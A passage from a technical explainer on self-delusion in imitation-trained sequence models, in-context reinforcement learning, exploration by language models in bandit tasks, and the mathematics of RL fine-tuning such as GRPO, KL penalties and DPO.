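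4. Add the model's own action to the history, and let the environment respond to it.
5. Train the model to predict this response, and return to step 2.

In the two-box game, a model that opens box 1 during training now finds a frog half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability ½. Because its choices no longer depend on where the prize is, ordinary prediction on these histories gives the same answer as intervention. DAgger also has an expert label the learner's own histories, but it does this to correct for imperfect predictions, whereas self-delusion occurs even with perfect predictions and unlimited data.

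Language complicates the method because either party may write any word. The model has to learn separately what follows a token when it received that token and when it wrote it. Three tokens with two possible values each can form 8 histories, or 64 if the histories also record which party wrote each token.

Recorded demonstrations are not enough for this kind of training. If the model picks a different action from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show how the environment would have responded. Another recording that starts with the model's action may involve a different hidden variable. In the two-box game, every recording that starts with box 1 ends with a prize, and the stagehand's game would have produced the same recordings. To choose between the two explanations, the developer has to assume something about the hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings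 alone as an open problem in 2021.

Later work makes such assumptions explicit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes methods for cases where the expert knows a hidden context that stays fixed throughout an episode. It also describes conditions on the causal diagram under which an imitator can match the expert exactly. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) also starts from a causal diagram.

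A related problem, causal confusion, can occur even when the record contains everything the expert used. A clone of a driver might learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, because the light and the braking usually go together. The recording also shows the pedestrian who made the driver brake, so the clone could have learned the right rule.

### When the delusion is small

Suppose each game in the record also includes a label naming the box with the prize, and the label is right 90% of the time. The model now follows the label in 90% of games. It still predicts a prize with certainty after every choice, but it wins 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so the average error falls from 50 percentage points to 18. If the label is right 99% of the time, the error is 2 points. If it is always right, conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

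*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in a controlled test comparing an ordinary sequence model with one that has the true causal structure. As the hidden variable's influence grew from zero to its maximum, the sequence model's mean squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the causal model's stayed near 0.04. In a further test, the causal model's advantage fell by 48% as the observations became more informative about the hidden variable.

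Training a model on its own actions and their real consequences also removes the delusion, as Douglas and colleagues prove for simple cases. A record of the model's own two-box games would contain as many frogs as prizes, so a model trained on it would give the prize a probability of ½. This method needs no expert, unlike counterfactual teaching, but the training data must include the consequences. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text merely goes back into a web corpus, training on it confirms the model's delusions.

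Douglas and colleagues tested this kind of retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The code was always the same for the first ten switches and random for the last five. An expert that knew the whole code flipped only the wrong switches, which opened the lock. A small transformer trained on these games learned that the lock opens after such a sequence of flips. When it chose the flips itself, it predicted success even though it had guessed the last five settings.

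The experiment measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's prediction of success and the true probability. Before the transformer trained on its own attempts, it scored ln 4 ≈ 1.386, the same as a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. After it trained on those attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, it scored 0.177. Its predictions became much more accurate, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The expert recordings were still useful, because a model that learned from random attempts alone opened just 0.05%.

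### When the hidden variable is the player

The same paper describes a second problem, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses actions as if its later actions would be those of the weaker agents in the training data. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, a coin toss decides the game whatever the player does next. Any other sequence loses.

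The best opening is obviously a diamond. But suppose that the training data come from players who choose every card at random. After opening with a diamond, they win only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. After a heart, they win half the time. Conditioning on a win therefore gives

$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

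The conditioned model opens with a diamond, the best card, less often than the random players did, because of the mistakes those players made after opening with one. The model would never make those mistakes after a diamond, because conditioning on a win makes it choose a diamond in both remaining rounds.

Now we let the model play and train it on only the games it wins. It wins every game it opens with a diamond but only half of those it opens with a heart, so the odds of a diamond opening double each time we do this.

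| Player | Diamond : heart | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1 : 1 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model conditioned on a win | 1 : 2 | 33% | 67% |
| After one retraining | 1 : 1 | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 2 : 1 | 67% | 83% |
| After three | 4 : 1 | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy if the original players sometimes took each possible action in every situation.

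The example depends on the coin toss because, as in the text adventure, a policy that conditions exactly on a win would always win a game that involved no chance.

According to *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025), the error arises because the conditioned model selects actions that would lead to a win if the original players made the later choices, although the model will make those choices itself. The paper also shows that when chance affects only the reward, each retraining is equivalent to conditioning the original model on a stricter kind of success. In the card game, retraining once is the same as conditioning on cards that would win twice in a row. A heart opening would win twice in a row a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a single win.

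They also point out that a coherent policy, meaning one consistent with its own future behaviour, can still be poor, for example if it responds only weakly to differences in expected reward. In 140 small random decision problems, however, return and coherence rose together over four retrainings, and the correlation within each problem averaged 0.98. They did not test sequence models, but suggest chess as a next experiment.

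Douglas and colleagues had already trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They conditioned it on winning and had it play a random opponent. With a win scored as 1 and a draw as ½, it averaged 0.71 when it went first. This rose to 0.82 after one round of training on its own games and 0.83 after two. Its score when it went second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it always went first in the games used for retraining.

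In games where the model went first, incoherence (measured as the KL divergence between the model's play with and without the request to win) fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the theory predicts that incoherence disappears only in the limit. But it means the experiment doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the improvement in play.

### Tests on large language models

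Tests on large language models are less direct because nobody knows all the hidden variables behind the web text used to train them. The tests mostly check whether an answer in the context makes the model more confident in that answer when it shouldn't.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between two latitudes for a city and then answered again, with or without advice from a fictitious second model. The first answer was either shown to them or replaced with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With no advice, it was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden, but overconfident by 21 percentage points when it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview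 were also less likely to change a visible answer.

A model's earlier answer contains no new information about a city's latitude, so the rise in confidence is what self-delusion predicts. But the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. A good reasoner would do the reverse, since only someone else's answer can be new evidence. The result also rules out the simplest explanation, that the model treats every statement in its context as equally informative. The hidden variable may be the speaker's opinion, because people usually stand by an answer they have just given. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

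Planted answers give a cleaner intervention because the experimenter chooses them. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier. Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy fell by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning and 36% on coding. Wrong suggestions from the user lowered accuracy more, by 39% and 45%, so these losses do not depend on the model treating the error as its own. On controversial claims, however, a planted earlier answer reversed the model's position 28% of the time, compared with 18% for a user's opinion.

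Models sometimes reject a planted wrong answer when the question contains clear evidence against it. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and planted the wrong answer, Gemma rejected it 74.5% of the time. But Nam and colleagues found that a model's initial accuracy on a question barely predicted whether a planted error would mislead it, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

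They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers did little to protect small models from planted errors. Including such errors in the training prompts raised accuracy by 43% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning when the errors appeared as the model's own, and by 60% when they came from the user. This suggests that a model has to practise on histories that contain mistakes, which single questions don't provide. Even then, the models did not necessarily get better at correcting their own failed attempts. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested on running totals were unaffected by planted mistakes, so not all current models have this weakness.

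Hallucinations also tend to follow one another within an answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in long answers from open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after another unsupported claim. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it was 1.71 times as likely, although that model made fewer errors overall.

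Some of this correlation could arise because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti reduces that problem by separately analyzing answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, and the correlation remains. In another experiment, a stronger model guided token choice only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21–60% of the second errors. The first error therefore doesn't make the second inevitable. But the guidance adds information from the stronger model, so its success doesn't show that the original model had treated its own claim as evidence.

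*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers an explanation without a hidden variable, in which repeating a wrong answer strengthens the associations that produced it. For instance, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely, whoever wrote it. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could train one model on text by writers who had looked up the facts, and an otherwise identical model on text by writers who were guessing. Self-delusion predicts that a planted claim would raise confidence much more in the first model, while association alone predicts little difference.

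## Can a model explore and learn without changing its weights?

The agent that used Thompson sampling on the five-armed bandit chose better arms over time without changing its rule for choosing. Each new reward became part of the history, which changed the probabilities the rule gave. A transformer with fixed weights can improve in the same way if its context contains past actions and their rewards.

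A very simple rule can explore and learn without itself changing. Suppose a machine has two arms, one that pays 1 75% of the time and another that pays 1 25% of the time. The player repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. The first pull is a guess and earns 0.5 on average. From the second pull on, the player chooses the better arm 75% of the time and earns 0.625 on average. The average stays there because the rule uses only the last round. A rule that counted each arm's wins and losses over the whole history could approach 0.75.

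Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) attributes the name to *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It requires a context that includes rewards and enough history, and training that produces weights able to use that context well.

### Copying an algorithm while it learns

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on the complete learning histories of another algorithm:

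1. Choose many related tasks, such as a maze with the goal in different places.
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each task from scratch, and save every observation, action and reward in order, from the first clumsy episode to the last good one.
3. Cut out stretches that cover several episodes.
4. Train the transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch.
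5. Give the transformer a new task and an empty context. Let it act, add the results to the context, and keep them when a new episode starts.

The loss is the same as in behaviour cloning, but the demonstrator is still learning. It tends to play a little better in each episode than in the ones before, so a model that predicts the next action accurately has to predict the improvement too.

Laskin and colleagues tested this in Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent observes only its own position and gets a reward when it stands on the goal. A harder version hides a key and a door, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. The model was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and played the rest nearly optimally with its weights frozen. Learning began to appear when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

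Laskin and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model only on records from fully trained experts, and it failed to explore in most of the environments. An expert that already knows where the goal is walks straight there, so its records don't show how to search or what to do when a square turns out to be empty. The expert's moves also depend on a goal position that the records don't show, so the model may treat its own first steps as evidence that the goal lies ahead. When the researchers filled the context with play from a half-trained agent, the expert-trained model stayed at roughly that level, while the model trained by algorithm distillation improved until it was nearly optimal.

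A test with ten-armed bandits checked whether the model had just memorised which arms tend to give rewards. The source algorithm was upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms it has tried less often. In training, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms. At test time they were mostly on even-numbered arms, and the model still did nearly as well as UCB.

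A model trained to imitate a learning algorithm can learn faster than the algorithm itself. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a learning history, so each episode in the data improved more on the one before it, and the model needed fewer episodes than its source. The source algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores.

### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues took a different approach in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their decision-pretrained transformer never sees another algorithm improve. The developer trains it as follows:

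1. Draw a task at random, for example a bandit with five unknown average payouts.
2. Collect a set of interactions with it, which can come from random play.
3. Pick a situation and label it with the optimal action, which the developer can work out because the task is known.
4. Train the transformer to predict that label from the situation and the interactions, using shorter and longer portions of the set.

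At test time the set starts empty. The model samples an action from its prediction, the harness adds the result to the set, and the cycle repeats.

Exploration arises without being specified in this recipe because the logarithmic loss rewards a model for matching proportions. Each of five arms is the best in a fifth of the training tasks, so the model gives each a probability of 20% before it has any data. Wins and losses then shift these probabilities as they did for the bandit agent that treated its pulls as interventions, so choosing an arm by sampling from them is Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the general form, posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a whole task that fits the data and follows the best policy for it. The network doesn't have to perform these steps separately. The exploration depends on sampling, so a harness that always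 took the most probable action would remove it.

Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for a model that has fitted its training distribution perfectly and is tested on tasks from the same distribution. They also require that whoever collected the interactions had no private knowledge of the task. If an expert who favours the best arm had collected them, the model would learn to treat each pull as evidence that the arm is good. It would then treat its own pulls as evidence too, an error called self-delusion.

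In tasks with several steps, a posterior sampler picks one hypothesis and follows it for a whole episode. A model that samples again at each step might head for one corner of a room and then for another. The proof therefore covers a version that also receives its own earlier moves in the episode as input. The version in the experiments did not receive them, so it only approximates posterior sampling on these tasks.

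On five-armed bandits, the model matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls. Lee and colleagues also tested it in a 10 × 10 Dark Room with goals it had never seen. Given data from random exploration with an average return of 1.1, it scored 61.5. It also solved new rooms faster than algorithm distillation did. In another bandit test, the arms' payouts followed a shared pattern. The data came from a Thompson sampler that ignored this pattern, but the model learned to use it and clearly outperformed the sampler. It could do this because its training labels were the true best arms rather than the sampler's choices.

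The drawback is that training requires the optimal action for every training task. Labels from agents trained by reinforcement learning worked almost as well in Dark Room, but they require training a separate agent for each task.

### What the network could be computing

These experiments show that a transformer can behave like a learning algorithm, but not how. Two theoretical papers from 2026 show that a very small network has room for one. Both use linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, and both concern temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a value estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. For a trajectory of $n$ steps the update is

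$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w^\top x_{i+1} - w^\top x_i\right)x_i.$$

Each situation is a list of numbers $x_i$, and its estimated value is $w^\top x_i$, the sum of those numbers weighted by $w$. The step size is $\alpha$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate.

*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) constructs weights for which each step of written reasoning carries out exactly one such update. The model writes down a new $w$, reads it back and improves it again. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the trajectory, after which further reasoning on the same data doesn't help. The result covers estimating how good a fixed policy is, but not choosing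 actions.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extend the construction to algorithms that also improve the policy. They prove that training on a teacher's updates leads to the right weights if the weights start close enough and the tasks are sufficiently varied. But their transformer only outputs new parameters, which a separate program uses to act and collect the next trajectory. Neither paper shows that a large language model computes anything like this.

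### Longer histories, weaker data and costly mistakes

Learning histories are long, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length. The usual remedy is to drop the oldest steps. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) instead uses a second transformer to compress these steps into a fixed number of vectors, which the main model receives alongside the recent steps.

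Ma and colleagues also describe algorithm distillation as a form of posterior sampling, in which the model infers the task from the history and acts as the source algorithm would on that task. But if the history is complete, the source algorithm's choice depends only on the history, not on the task, so the model just copies that choice. Inferring the task matters when the context window has cut off part of the history that the algorithm was using.

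Their test interrupted a bandit task after 50 pulls with a stretch of random actions that earned no reward, then let the task continue. A model with a short window lost what it had learned and had to explore again. A model with a long window retained the information when the interruption lasted 50 steps, as in training. With interruptions of 100 or 200 steps, the long-window model did much worse, while Ma and colleagues' compressed memory still performed about as well as UCB.

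Good training data are also scarce, since most organisations have records of mediocre decisions rather than optimal ones or complete learning runs. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a transformer on such records but weight each action by $e^{A/\eta}$. The advantage $A$ is how much more return the action brings than the recorded policy's average in that situation, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights differ. At $\eta = 1$, an action one point better than average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action one point worse counts 0.37 times as much. Two further transformers estimate the advantages.

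Dong and colleagues tested their method on two navigation tasks, using data with less than 30% of the optimal reward. It was competitive with the decision-pretrained transformer, which had optimal labels, while the same model without the method's weighting did poorly. The data still included some optimal moves by design. The researchers acknowledge that a model is unlikely to infer near-optimal actions from purely random play without other information.

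Exploration can also do damage, so *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) gives each episode a budget for costs such as hitting obstacles. The demonstrator is a hand-designed program that searches more widely when more of the budget is left, then exploits what it has found. The distilled model also predicts the cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the harness multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-\lambda \hat c}$ before rescaling. The harness raises $\lambda$ after an episode that goes over budget and lowers it after one that stays under.

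Compared with keeping $\lambda$ at zero, this reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five test environments. For a simulated four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, however, the share fell only from 21.0% to 18.4%, and the average amount over budget per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining violations were larger. Kwon and colleagues also found lower final returns than with ordinary safe distillation in four of the five environments. The method doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget.

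### Do general language models explore?

Unlike chatbots, all the models discussed so far were trained specifically to learn in context. The logarithmic loss does not reward an action for the information it would reveal. Pre-training rewards a model for exploring only where the writers of its text explored, and finished programs and tutorials usually leave out the failed attempts.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play a bandit game with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In each of 100 rounds, the prompt described the game and gave the results so far, and the model chose the next button. The researchers combined five two-way choices into 32 prompt designs: buttons or advertisements, a hint about exploring or none, a raw or summarised history, one option or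 a set of probabilities as the answer, and written reasoning or none.

Total reward is too noisy to compare agents over so few rounds, so the researchers counted the games in which an agent never chose the best button in the second half.

| Agent | Never chose the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
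| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 60% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with hint | 70% |
| GPT-4 with hint, summary and reasoning | 0% |

The greedy algorithm tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward. In 40% of games the best button gives no reward on its first try, and in 87% at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first try. Both happen in 35% of games, and the algorithm then never returns to the best button, because that button's average stays at zero while another's stays above zero. GPT-4 with the basic prompt failed about as often, but it was not simply greedy, since it pressed the button with the highest average in only 52% of rounds.

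Each GPT-4 row covers only ten games, so the differences between 50% and 70% mean little. Longer runs support the main contrast. Over 500 rounds, the basic prompt failed in more than 60% of 20 games. GPT-4 with the hint, summary and reasoning was the only successful combination of model and prompt in the study. It failed in 3% of 40 games over 200 rounds, and replacing the summary with the raw history raised this to 12%. With two prompts that asked for probabilities, GPT-4 had the opposite problem and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

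Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the larger two tried 65%. Most of them stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds. Without writing out their reasoning, all three tried about 25%.

The smallest model also copied the most common action in its context. When the researchers filled the history with repetitions of one button, it chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward, while the largest model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that supervised pre-training causes this habit. That would make sense, because the most frequent action in recordings of a competent person is often a good one, though a model's own repetition of an action doesn't show that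 the action is good.

In another experiment, researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In about 60% of those cases it pressed the best button among those it had already tried, so its written reasoning was a poor guide to its policy.

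### What makes them explore more

The simplest remedy is to have the harness do the exploring. When Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every button once at the start, the largest Gemma model performed almost as well as UCB, so it could use information that it would not have gathered on its own. Summaries also help, because the model no longer has to keep track of past results itself. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averages per action are of little use when each situation comes up only once or twice, as it does in most real work.

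Further training changes the policy itself. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and the rewards that followed. The share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the context contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. Adding a bonus for untried buttons during training raised the share tried from 50% to 70%. Exploring during training is a separate problem from exploring with fixed weights, but it can help a model learn to explore once its weights are fixed.

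Imitation worked at least as well when the demonstrations contained exploration. Schmied and colleagues recorded 32,000 games played by UCB and trained the small model to predict its moves, after which the model performed about as well as UCB. This is essentially algorithm distillation applied to a language model. The model learned to explore in bandit problems, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would also explore in other tasks, such as debugging a program.

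GPT-4 and Gemma 2 are old models, so we can't infer from their failure rates how often current models fail. Xie and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Song and others in which language models improved consistently over several rounds when the prompt included a numerical reward for each attempt. This is in-context reinforcement learning in a general model, but it doesn't show that the models explored, because a model can also improve by refining its best attempt so far, as a greedy agent would.

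Experiments with neutral buttons don't show how an option's name affects exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) measures how many options a model tries, how often it switches and how much reward it loses, and reports that word associations bias the choice between exploring and exploiting. For instance, a label such as "reliable" could attract a model before it has seen any rewards. This bias can save time when names are informative, as they often are in a software project, but a misleading name may keep the model from trying the option that works.

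## What does reinforcement learning change?

An agent that learns in context loses its lessons when the context ends. Reinforcement learning stores them in the weights. The model writes answers, a program or a second network scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x p(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p(x)$ is the share of training prompts that are $x$, and $y$ runs over all the answers that the model could write.

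Pre-training matches the proportions in the training text, so if writers continue the India prompt with "New Delhi" 42% of the time, it moves the model's probability for that answer toward 0.42. When reinforcement learning rewards that answer, the expected reward keeps rising until the probability reaches 1. The training text is also on-policy, meaning the model generates it, so the model can unlearn some of its self-delusion if the text includes the consequences of its actions.

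### The policy gradient

To raise $J$, a developer needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. Nobody can list every possible answer, but a short derivation gives a form that a few samples can estimate. For one prompt,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

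The second step uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The third writes the answer's log-probability as a sum over its tokens. Each term $\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the change in the weights that makes one token more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can come from a test suite or a program that compares two numbers.

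An answer's probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the model's own answers is zero. Subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the answer from the reward therefore leaves the gradient the same on average. The usual choice is the average reward, which makes the estimate less noisy. In the India example, the reward for "New Delhi" becomes 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, and the reward for every other answer becomes −0.42. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with above-average reward and lowers it for the rest.

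*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on its mathematical language model, points out that supervised training fits the same formula, with text written by people and a weight of 1 on every token. Rejection sampling falls between supervised training and reinforcement learning, because the model writes the answers but trains only on the correct ones. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling worked better when the answers came from the current version of the model instead of the original. Adding negative weights for poor answers improved the results further.

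### GRPO with four answers

The same report introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which estimates the average reward by sampling several answers to one question. With four answers to "What is 17 × 6?", one round goes as follows:

1. Sample four answers from the current model, say 102, 112, 96 and 107, each with its written reasoning.
2. Score them: 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. Subtract the group's average, 0.25, and divide by its standard deviation, 0.43. The results are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.
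4. Give every token in an answer that answer's number as its advantage.
5. Update the weights, so that the tokens of the first answer become more likely and those of the other three less likely.
6. Sample new answers from the updated model and repeat.

If two of the four answers were right, the advantages would be 1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2027) avoids this by replacing one failed answer with a teacher's correct one, and phases the teacher out later in training.

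Step 5 has a safeguard from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Let $r_t$ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the answer was sampled, and let $A$ be its advantage. The quantity to maximise is

$$\min\left(r_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right).$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in the right answer stops improving the training objective once that probability is 20% above its old value. This matters when developers make several updates on the same answers. It also limits the effect of a mismatch that Han and Hu describe. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights. Correcting for this over a whole answer requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. If each ratio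 were 1.01, the product for 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000. Ratios for single tokens stay close to 1, but an update that uses them separately only approximates the true gradient.

PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward after each token. The critic is often as large as the model itself, and GRPO saves that memory by using the group average instead. This may lose little precision. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter critic's estimates had a mean error of 0.161 on unfamiliar mathematics problems, compared with 0.164 for the plain group average. However, giving all tokens the same advantage is crude, and better ways to divide the reward are a separate topic.

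Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. During training, the developers sampled 64 answers to each question and scored them with a learned reward model.

### The penalty for moving away

If training only maximises reward and one text has the highest reward, the best policy writes that text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this problem distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because any probability on the second-best text lowers the expected reward.

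The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

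$Z$ is the sum of $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the best policy is $\pi^*$, which gives each answer the probability $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$.

Suppose a right answer starts with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with 0.9, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At $\beta$ = 0.5, the right answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and the wrong one's stays at 0.9, so the right answer ends with probability 0.74/1.64 ≈ 0.45, still less likely than the wrong one. At $\beta$ = 0.2, the right answer's weight is multiplied by e⁵ ≈ 148 instead, and its probability rises to 0.94.

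| Right answer starts at | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | almost 1 |
| one in a million | 0.000007 | 0.00015 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows where training would end if it found the optimum, but it may not get there. With 64 samples per question, an answer with a probability of one in a million appears in only about one in 15,600 groups of samples, and training can't reinforce it until it appears.

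### Two readings of the optimum

Korbak and colleagues observe that $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, then the evidence is that probability, and the best policy is the starting model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Return conditioning has the same structure, with the probability of the requested return as the evidence.

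On this view, training is variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is too complicated to compute. Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while some methods that only minimise a divergence from a target distribution do about as well as penalised reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training on human preferences.

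Rafailov and colleagues read the same optimum one token at a time. Let $V(s)$ be the best achievable reward from the partial text $s$, minus the penalties still to come. At the optimum, every token satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the text with token $a$ added. In the India example with $\beta$ = 0.5, the value is 0.65 at the prompt and 0.85 after "New". Training should therefore raise "New" from 0.6 to 0.89 and "Delhi" from 0.7 to 0.95. The left side is 0.20 for "New", exactly the gain in value. So a comparison of the trained model with its starting point shows how much each token improved the prospects, although the reward came only at the end.

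This gives a new interpretation of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which a human preferred one. DPO needs no separate reward network. It adds up the left side of the equation over the tokens of each answer and trains the model to give the preferred answer the larger sum. The original derivation treated a whole answer as one action, but Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO also learns rewards for single tokens. However, the equation is exact only at the optimum. Any model's logits are optimal values for some reward, so the interpretation is informative only if that reward is the one used in training.

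### What remains of prediction

After training at $\beta$ = 0.2, the model's probability of 0.94 for the right answer no longer estimates how often people write it. The original 0.1 was a better estimate. Training does preserve the ratios between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. If the right answer had two wordings with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, they end at 0.75 and 0.19, still four to one. The starting model thus acts as a prior over behaviour, and its tendencies carry over wherever the reward does not favour one behaviour over another.

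Real training may not follow the formula closely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping early at a chosen KL divergence, and doubts that the Bayesian result strictly holds for early stopping. Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. Wu, Wang and colleagues leave it out because it has minimal effect on performance, and *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta$ to zero. Without the penalty, the formal optimum is again the collapsed policy, and the model stays near its starting point only because training takes a limited number of small steps.

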